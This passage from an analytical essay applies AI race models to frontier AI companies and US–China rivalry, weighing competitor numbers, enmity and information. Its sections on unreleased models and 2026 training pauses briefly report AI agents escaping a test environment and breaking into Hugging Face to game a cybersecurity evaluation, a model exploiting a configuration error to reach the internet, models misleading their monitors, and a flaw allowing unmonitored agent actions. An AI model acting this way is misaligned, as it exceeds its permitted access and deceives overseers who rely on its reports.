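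The wording of the prompt also affected the model's choices. The researchers replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the model several different stories about the same game. Six of the stories changed its behaviour when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. The model also failed the comprehension test for this part of the study. A choice labelled Unsafe may therefore be a reaction to the prompt rather than a judgement about risk and reward. The seven endpoints did not take the main test, so it is unknown how well they understood the game.

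Only two OpenAI models played in larger groups:

| Share of Unsafe choices | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model's rate rises or falls steadily with the number of players. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of competition itself, because a larger group also changes the payoffs and lengthens the prompt. Under the game's formula, when everyone chooses Safe in a round, each player gets 1 unit with two players, a third of a unit with three, and −0.2 units with five. There is also no matching two-player condition, and each combination of model, risk level and group size has only ten races.

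In these larger groups, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent). But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect that it was leading because it had often chosen Unsafe, a problem that also affects the human data.

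The executive's description had the largest effect. In the models tested with all six descriptions, going from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The researchers also wrote descriptions of executives who saw the race as zero-sum, which is close to varying enmity, but the paper gives results only for the risk-taking descriptions.

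Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory because the pilot studies were small, used mixed procedures and did not follow a plan fixed before the results were known. They want matched runs that pass the comprehension checks before anyone draws firmer conclusions.

### How the game differs from the race models

The experiments do not include a disaster that harms every player. If they did, people might be more careful because their choices could hurt others. They might also be less careful, because a reckless rival could harm even a cautious player, who would therefore have less to protect. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

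Both players always see each other's position, so the game corresponds to a race with good information. The stakes are also fixed. A loser keeps roughly 5 to 18 units, while a winner who avoids a setback gets more than 100. Losing is therefore almost as bad as suffering a setback, which corresponds to an enmity of roughly 0.9 on the 2013 scale. With two players, high enmity and good information, the game is closest to a race between two hostile states whose spies find out everything, and it matches neither the companies nor the states in this comparison.

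The participants were also individuals playing for a few pounds. A company or government decides through committees, has staff who can object, and may spend months on a choice that participants had to make within two minutes.

Other experiments vary some of what this game holds fixed. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2002 study by the economist Daniel Zizzo as a rare experiment on repeated patent races, in which players compete to be first with an invention. More of the evidence comes from contests, where players spend money they can't get back for a better chance of winning a prize. Spending in a contest resembles haste in a race because the player gives something up and makes others less likely to win. But these contests have no disaster, so they can show only how hard people compete.

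### More rivals

In a contest where each player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending, each player should spend less when they have more rivals. *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2014) tested this with groups of two, four and nine. Each player had 1,200 tokens per period and could spend any number of them competing for a prize of 1,000 tokens. The contest ran for ten periods, with new groups each period.

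| Players | Equilibrium spending per player | Average spending per player | Group's spending compared with the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 66% |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 120% |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 293% |

Individual spending hardly changed with group size, so total spending rose almost in proportion to the number of players. Groups of nine spent nearly three times the prize's value. Players in larger groups also learned less from experience. In pairs, 65 percent of spending changes were in the direction that would have earned the player more in the previous period, compared with 49 percent in groups of nine, which is no better than chance.

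This is a problem for models such as Polborn's, in which competitors hold back when they have many rivals. If people don't hold back when their odds are lower, extra rivals may not make the race safer. Spending also varied more within the larger groups, where many players spent almost nothing and a few spent a great deal. A player's chance of winning rises with its spending, so the winner will tend to be a heavy spender. If only the winner's safety matters, extra rivals could therefore make the race more dangerous even when average spending stays the same.

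Earlier contest experiments mostly found that people spend less when they have more opponents, but in those studies costs, prizes or the decision to enter also varied. List, van Soest and colleagues show in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* that, in theory, effort should rise with the number of contestants when very good luck is common and fall when it is rare. With many contestants, the winner has usually been lucky. If good luck is common, several others will be close behind, and a little extra effort could decide the contest.

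The number of players also affects whether they can learn to hold back. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2021), in *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests*, compared groups of two and three over 25 periods, with a prize of 180 tokens. Some participants faced the same rivals throughout, while others got new ones at random in each period. Their average bids were:

| Players | Equilibrium bid | Same rivals throughout | New rivals each period |
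|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 53.9 | 58.9 |
| 3 | 40 | 59.6 | 56.5 |

Playing the same rivals repeatedly lowered bids in pairs but not in groups of three. Baik and colleagues interpret this as tacit collusion, meaning restraint without an explicit agreement. In a pair, a player can match a rival's high or low bid, but in a group of three, a high bid meant to punish one rival also hurts the other. In market experiments, collusion is likewise common between two firms and rare among more.

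The difference in pairs is only 5 tokens and comes from four sessions of 18 people each. It shrinks to 0.7 tokens after controlling for earlier bids and other factors, though it remains statistically significant. This limited evidence favours the two states, since each could direct its response at its only competitor. Five companies could not do this as easily, and any one of them can also spoil the others' restraint.

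### Hostility between players

Enmity in the race models concerns the stakes, and the closest evidence on it comes from tournaments. In the studies that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often take more risks when more of the reward goes to the winner and when their own chance of winning is low. This agrees with the models' prediction that higher enmity reduces safety, although the studies concern personal risks, not danger to others.

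Personal feeling towards a rival can affect behaviour even when the stakes are the same. Mago, Samak and Sheremeta (2016), in *Facing Your Opponents*, found that people put less wasteful effort into a contest when the researchers identified the players by photograph. Staff who move between AI companies know many of their rivals personally, and officials in two hostile governments probably know far fewer, so this effect would widen the gap in enmity between company races and state races. However, seeing a stranger's photograph in a laboratory is very different from knowing them personally.

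Competition may also create some of the hostility. Hagenbach and Kranton (2023), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Motivated Social Perceptions*, told participants about the preferences and backgrounds of their counterparts and then had them work for bonus pay. Those who competed against their counterparts for the bonus reported having fewer traits in common with them than those who worked in a cooperative setting, even though they were paid for correct answers. In the race models, enmity is fixed. If racing makes rivals seem less similar, companies that begin with mild enmity may become more hostile. However, enmity in the models is how much a competitor loses from a rival's success, and the experiment does not show that this would rise.

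### Information about rivals

Mago and colleagues also found that telling players how much effort others had made did not change total effort, but it reduced the differences between players and changed how they adjusted over time. This suggests that better information does neither harm nor good in a race where the average matters. If the most reckless competitor determines the danger, however, narrower differences could make the race safer.

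In the experiment by Baik and colleagues, players saw every bid in their group after each period. Without this information about past conduct, they could not have rewarded a low bid or punished a high one. It is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh study than to the information about capabilities in the 2013 model. None of these experiments hides or reveals who is more capable, so they cannot show whether knowing a rival's capability makes people more reckless. They do suggest that seeing a rival's conduct matters for restraint, so two states that can't observe each other's progress might lose much of the advantage of having only one rival.

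## Evidence on the three parameters for frontier AI companies

As of December 2026, between two and seven American companies compete at the frontier of AI, depending on how close to the lead a company must be to count. Their enmity on the 2013 scale is probably between 0.1 and 0.5. They know a lot about one another's released models, less about unreleased ones, and least about how much care rivals take.

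### How many companies are near the frontier

The strictest definition counts only companies that have recently held the lead. One commentator, the newsletter writer Alberto, named two in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought the others would find it hard to catch up. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he cited revenues, benchmark scores and a solution to Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem in mathematics.

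A looser definition includes every company within a few months of the lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay of 30 November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The quoted passage doesn't name the companies, but a reasonable list is the four whose leaders backed a slowdown in September: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, called xAI in older sources).

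The widest definition counts companies that can pay for a frontier training run. In ChinaTalk's early 2025 interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and "perhaps Meta and xAI", and thought DeepSeek might be joining them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Amazon and Microsoft also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Adding them makes seven American companies, although forum membership doesn't prove that a company could build a leading model.

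The last two columns of the table use the 2013 formula for public information at μ = 1, which gives two fully hostile states a risk of 67 percent.

| Definition | Companies | Number | Risk at e = 0.2 | Risk at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent lead | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 | 19% | 42% |
| Within a few months of the lead | The same, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI | 4 | 33% | 61% |
| Able to pay for a frontier run | The same, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft | 7 | 48% | 75% |

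The number of companies to count as competitors depends on how the danger arises. In the 2013 model with public information, only the gap between the top two companies matters, so a company with no chance of coming first or second adds nothing to the risk. For judging whether a pause can last, the wider count is better, because any company able to advance the frontier can undermine the others' restraint. Four or five is a reasonable central estimate.

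The number of competitors may also fall as costs rise, because few companies could raise as much money as Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

### Personal feuds and the cost of coming second

Some of the people who run these companies dislike each other. Fortune (2024) described Musk as still resentful about losing control of OpenAI while he recruited staff for xAI. Yet two years later, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both endorsed the same proposal by a third competitor. Their feud is weak evidence about enmity in the model's sense, which is how bad a rival's safe success would be compared with a disaster.

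The companies' public statements in 2026 sound mild. According to The Decoder, Anthropic called in June for an option to pause AI development, and a few days later OpenAI floated the idea of slowing it. In July, an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. Some of the signatories worked at OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one of them, Leo Gao, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

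On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. Altman also committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators.

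These endorsements are weaker evidence of low enmity than they seem. In the 2013 model, every team would gain from an agreement to be fully safe, even at an enmity of 1. A company that would hate to lose could therefore sincerely want everyone to slow down. The letter and the replies to Amodei are mainly evidence that people in the industry fear a disaster.

Statements about what a company would do if a rival were winning are more informative. OpenAI's Charter, which Felstead quotes, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Taken literally, that implies an enmity of about 0 towards such a rival. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was safety-conscious. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman,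 also says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A company that believed this would not regard a rival's success as a catastrophe, though a company could easily say it without believing it.

History suggests that coming second in a technology is usually bearable. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota is now just as important. The essay allows for an exception if AI compresses thousands of years of progress into a few. Many people at the frontier companies take that possibility seriously, so they may see more at stake than the history of cars would suggest.

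These considerations give a rough range for a company's enmity on the 2013 scale, using the earlier formula W/(1 + C). For a company, W is 1 − f, where f is the share of the winner's payoff that a loser keeps. C is the harm its leaders count beyond the loss of the company itself, relative to the value of a safe win.

| Share of the winner's payoff that a loser keeps (f) | C = 0 | C = 1 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
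| 25% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The top left value, 0.75, is the baseline in Gan's model of three companies. It describes a company that cares only about its own profits and expects to lose most of them if it comes second. Leaders say they care about more than profits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. If such fears are sincere and a loser keeps at least half of what the winner gets, enmity is 0.5 or less. But even at 0.5, five companies would be about as dangerous as the two states at μ = 1.

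Enmity probably also differs from company to company. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have other large businesses to fall back on, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on AI. According to Alberto, OpenAI and Anthropic are also the leaders. In the 2013 model, the second team's enmity forces the top team to cut safety, so averaging enmity over all seven companies would understate the pressure to do so.

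A company can also race hard without enmity if it thinks a rival would be careless. Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to make others adopt them. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to do this, which induces others to race as well. The 2013 model does not include distrust of a rival's safety work, because everyone in it agrees on how safe each team is. Such distrust acts more like the extra motive in Tan's model, where each state believes its own system is safer.

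### What rivals can learn about capability

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and competitors learn from one another's releases and train on one another's outputs. Companies also volunteer some internal figures. In September, OpenAI published data on how far AI had automated the company's research. In mid-August, experiments per researcher were at their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

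On 30 November, OpenAI promised to publish regular results for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI regards it as the nearest thing to an IQ for models. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* adds that Pachocki admitted that each laboratory calculates perplexity differently, which makes results hard to compare between companies.

Staff also carry knowledge between companies. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was working at Anthropic by September 2024, when only three of OpenAI's original team of 11 remained. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team for keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, also moved to Anthropic in 2024. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had earlier worked at OpenAI. Competition for staff extends beyond the frontier companies. According to Felstead, Meta hired an engineer from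 Apple in 2025 with a pay package of more than $200 million. These cases show that the companies draw on the same people, but not how many people move each year. Researchers who leave also know only what their old employer had when they left.

Unreleased models are the largest gap in what rivals can see. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who feared that these systems were becoming more powerful faster than humans could learn to control them. According to IBTimes UK's summary of her findings, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This supports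 the earlier doubt about treating internal systems as harmless until release.

TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In the worked case of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a four-month lag only slightly raises the lowest hazard rate at which two firms can sustain pacing, from 5 to about 5.4 percent a year, even if the rival learns nothing in the meantime. The lag would matter more if the hidden model helped to build its successor, as Amodei says AI systems increasingly do.

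The companies' information about capability therefore lies between the public and private cases of the 2013 model, which give considerably different risks. With four companies and an enmity of 0.2, the risk at μ = 1 is 33 percent with public information and 50 percent with private information. At μ = 2, the risk is higher with public information, at 18 percent compared with 8 percent. At this low enmity, the figures for private information are less reliable than those for public information.

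### What rivals can learn about safety effort

Testing a rival's model doesn't reveal how long the rival spent on safety or which checks it skipped. For that information, a company depends mostly on what its rival chooses to disclose.

Frontier AI companies do disclose some information. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot joint evaluation of alignment in 2025, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information. Felstead notes that the public knows very little about how this sharing works. SmarterX reports that in August 2026 OpenAI expected its expanded safety monitoring to use roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Rivals could use such an unusually concrete figure to judge how much OpenAI was spending on one kind of precaution.

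The companies also publish reports on the risks of their models. Thezvi finds these reports valuable because they often contain admissions that embarrass the company, but doubts that anyone could write reporting rules that would be hard for a reluctant company to game. According to Thezvi, Anthropic has written one safety framework to comply with a California law and another that it follows in practice.

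Companies also learn about rivals' safety practices through recruitment. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name such practices to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what attracts staff.

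Embedded evaluators were supposed to replace voluntary disclosure with direct observation. thezvi writes that the companies have so far let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even limited access can reveal serious problems. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

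Companies can partly see what their rivals are doing. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October and announced this about three weeks later, on 23 October. That delay is well under the three months assumed earlier for two companies that watch each other. But a company secretly breaking an agreement would not announce it, and outsiders would have little evidence of the breach. The New Indian Express points out that outsiders cannot tell a data centre training the next model from one handling everyday requests.

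### Did competition shorten testing or delay it?

The clearest complaints that competition eroded safety come from 2024. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history on a personal website, recounts that Leike's team had struggled to get computing power while OpenAI directed resources to commercial training. When he resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, which was less than a year old. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that half of the company's safety staff had left within several months. Both men were criticising a company they had left, but Leike at least knew directly what resources his team had received.

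*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, over several rounds in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that, if developers and governments carried on as usual, competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. The question covered races between states as well as companies, so the estimate doesn't show which worried the experts more.

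In 2026, however, both leading companies slowed parts of their training:

| Announced | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Length | After an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | Yes |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Yes |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | No, according to Amodei |

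The August pause came after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training through trial and error, while it tested safeguards on a smaller scale. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that during the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found.

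Companies have delayed releases as well as training. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. In November, according to TechTrenches, the company was also withholding some newer models from general release until it had better tools for detecting misuse.

These delays are hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom, in which no competitor would give up any speed. If companies are about three months apart, six weeks is nearly half of that gap, and 11 days is about an eighth. Anthropic's delay set it back less than its length suggests, because the company continued smaller-scale research in the meantime. UA.News reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and was transferring more than 100 other employees.

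Sceptics reply that incidents forced OpenAI's pauses. The dates support this, although SmarterX adds that OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that its next model might cross the company's own threshold for critical cyber capability. But forced pauses are consistent with the race models, which don't assume that companies hold back out of virtue. If a company learns from an incident that a disaster is more likely or would be worse than it thought, self-interest should lead it to take more care. It is more troubling that restraint may depend on early and fairly mild warnings, because in most of the models the first disaster ends the race.

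Amodei says that no incident or credible concern about one prompted Anthropic's delay, but the company's motives could still be mixed. One purpose was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft, which also keeps rivals from copying the model. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slower development would suit the companies financially because each new generation of models costs so much more to build. Fudenberg and Koh's race model omits development costs, so real companies may find restraint more attractive than the firms in that model do.

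TechTrenches raises a different doubt, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or could check when it begins. Anthropic also kept releasing products on schedule, including one model on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and two more on 9 November. Still, TechTrenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company mentioned the decision in October in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement would carry legal risk. In the same document, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

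Anthropic's new waiting period hints at how much competition still keeps companies from slowing down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. Its CEO, Amodei, wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic waits on its own. In Gan's model, too, companies choose a much slower pace under a common rule than in a race. The comparison is only suggestive, since Anthropic calls its own rule an experiment and may later extend it.

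OpenAI gives a similar reason for wanting shared standards. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI wants to prevent companies that take longer over testing and security from losing ground to faster competitors. The companies can't simply agree on such standards among themselves, because regulators might treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case can deter cooperation on safety, even when the fear has little legal basis. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

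## Evidence on the three parameters for rival states

Rival states have often misjudged each other's weapons programmes. Three well-documented cases are the fear of a German atomic bomb, the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 and the Soviet biological weapons programme. In each, a government or its scientists took serious risks while holding a false belief about a rival. These cases are weaker evidence for the race models than they look, and they only partly resemble the situation between the United States and China in December 2026.

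### The fear of a German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Physicists who had fled to Britain and the United States feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany had a head start, uranium from occupied Czechoslovakia and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. But the German army lost interest early in 1942 because it didn't expect a bomb in time for the war. German physicists continued with a modest project but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in a reactor, as Enrico Fermi's team did in Chicago in December 1942.

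American officials found strong evidence of this in November 1944, when Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a US intelligence mission called Alsos, read German scientists' papers in newly captured Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left after hearing that Germany had no bomb programme, but his colleagues stayed and the American project continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July.

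Besides the possibility of igniting the atmosphere, the government accepted dangers for speed and secrecy. The plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms by processing fuel before much of its radioactivity had decayed. Officials did not warn or evacuate the people who lived downwind of the first test.

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the US decision to press on with the atomic bomb partly by ignorance of German progress. That explanation fits 1942, when Teller raised his worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but not July 1945, when Germany had already lost the war. By then the government wanted the bomb for use against Japan, and some officials also had the Soviet Union in mind. A state that learns its rival has dropped out may therefore keep racing because it has another use for the technology.

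Poor intelligence made the Allies hurry, but it had the opposite effect in Germany. German physicists believed they were ahead, and their government saw no reason to rush. In August 1945, the British were holding ten German scientists in a country house, where hidden microphones recorded their disbelief at the news of Hiroshima.

Secrecy can also reveal a programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

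### The missile gap

In August 1958, ten months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, after the first successful spy satellites had photographed much of the country, the agencies lowered their estimate of the current number to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four, while the United States had dozens.

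Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted the high estimates, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he could not explain his doubts without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and his administration later planned a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

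The danger came mostly from the state of alert. The US Air Force feared that a surprise missile attack would destroy its bombers on the ground, so it kept some of them in the air, armed with nuclear weapons. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of the bombs from exploding.

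The danger continued after the error was corrected. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that it knew how weak the Soviet force was. The following year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for that weakness. The laggard gambled after its rival had learned how weak it was, much as the laggard does in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

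### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no sign of a weapons programme.

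The Soviet Union took this risk with its own population. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military cause until 1992.

The Americans had announced their decision to stop, so the Soviet belief that they had continued came from distrust rather than slow news. American deception may have contributed. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued that double agents working for the United States told Moscow that the American programme had continued in secret. But it's hard to know how much the false belief mattered. Soviet leaders may have wanted a weapon that their rival had given up, in which case better intelligence would have encouraged them.

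### How well these cases fit the race models

Only the atomic bomb was a race to be first, and one of its two main competitors had dropped out by 1942. In the missile build-up, the two sides competed over quantity. Neither could win by reaching a particular number first, and the state with fewer missiles could still deter an attack. The missile gap illustrates Emery-Xu and colleagues' point that a state that overestimates its rival may spend too much on capability, but it doesn't show how such a state would trade safety for speed near a finish line. The biological case fits the models even less, since one competitor had left and the other continued.

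Enmity and ignorance also occurred together in all three cases, so we can't use them to separate the two effects. The United States may have kept armed bombers in the air because it overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, but it might have been just as frightened of a hostile state with fewer missiles.

Writers also tend to pick cases like these because they were dangerous. Learning how often ignorance is harmless would require a list of every technology that rival states developed in secret, including those where nobody raced and nothing went wrong. Historians have less reason to write about such cases, but South Africa's hidden nuclear programme and Germany's complacency about the American bomb suggest that they exist. The three cases do show that a state can be wrong about its rival by a factor of a hundred and stay wrong for years, and that the rival may prefer not to correct the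 mistake.

### Whether two is the right number of states

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and no third state is close enough to feature in either government's plans for the race. In the 2013 model, with μ = 1 and private information, adding a third fully hostile state would raise the risk from 67 to 75 percent, so miscounting the competitors would matter less than misjudging their enmity.

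A more serious problem is whether a state is a competitor at all. In the models, a competitor chooses its own safety level, but private companies build the most capable American systems, and the federal government mostly lets them choose theirs. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at November's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The federal government also doesn't speak for every American authority. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed a California state senator who thought his state could try out cooperation with China before Washington did, according to 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

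Setting the number of competitors to two therefore works well for decisions that only governments can make, such as export controls, inspections or a treaty to pause. It works poorly for decisions about how long to test a particular AI model, because several companies in each country make those separately.

The Daily Jagran reports that Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies and wants to help developing nations build their own capabilities. A country that runs an open Chinese model isn't competing to be first, but it could still cause a disaster in the versions of the race models where losers' systems are also dangerous.

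### How hostile the two governments are

American officials describe the race in terms that suggest high enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

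Other statements are milder. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" or regime change, but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), military officials from the two countries held two rounds of talks in November, one on crisis communication and one on avoiding unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. They were also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but slowly, because the American side was divided over it.

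Chinese statements stress cooperation. Xi said in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A government that is behind has an interest in saying this because shared technology and shared rules would both help it catch up.

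The governments' actions are better evidence than their statements. The United States still allows Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip under licence. If it thought a safe Chinese success would be as bad as a catastrophe, it would be unlikely to let China buy chips that could help it succeed. China has ordered few of these chips while it builds its own chip industry, which Bessent thinks is "probably many years behind". If the Chinese government believed that the next year or two would decide the race, it would probably buy whatever chips it could get. Neither inference is certain, because some American officials may see sales as a way to keep China dependent, and smugglers may be supplying Chinese companies with better chips.

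The chip controls, however, show that Washington is willing to give up revenue to slow its rival, so both governments are also some way above zero enmity.

The stakes depend partly on whether AI could cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the worry that an advanced system might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. Other analysts think spies would soon erase any advantage. The loser of the race could bear defeat if it kept its deterrent, as these sceptics expect, but without one it might have to accept whatever terms the winner offered.

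We can roughly estimate enmity from these views with the earlier formula, W/(1 + C), where W is how much worse losing is than winning and C is how bad a disaster is.

| What defeat means | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loser keeps half the benefit (W = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| The loser gets nothing (W = 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Defeat is half as bad as victory is good (W = 1.5) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

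An enmity of 1 would mean that a government considered its rival's safe success as bad as a disaster that also struck its own people. Nothing either government has said or done recently implies this. A range of 0.3 to 0.75 seems reasonable, with the higher values for officials who expect AI to decide a war and doubt that it could escape human control. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, which suggests a low C and therefore a higher enmity for any given W.

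This estimate could soon be out of date because it depends partly on Trump and Xi personally. They met in May, September and November 2026 and planned a fourth meeting in December. Trump said in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

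### What each government can learn about the other's capability

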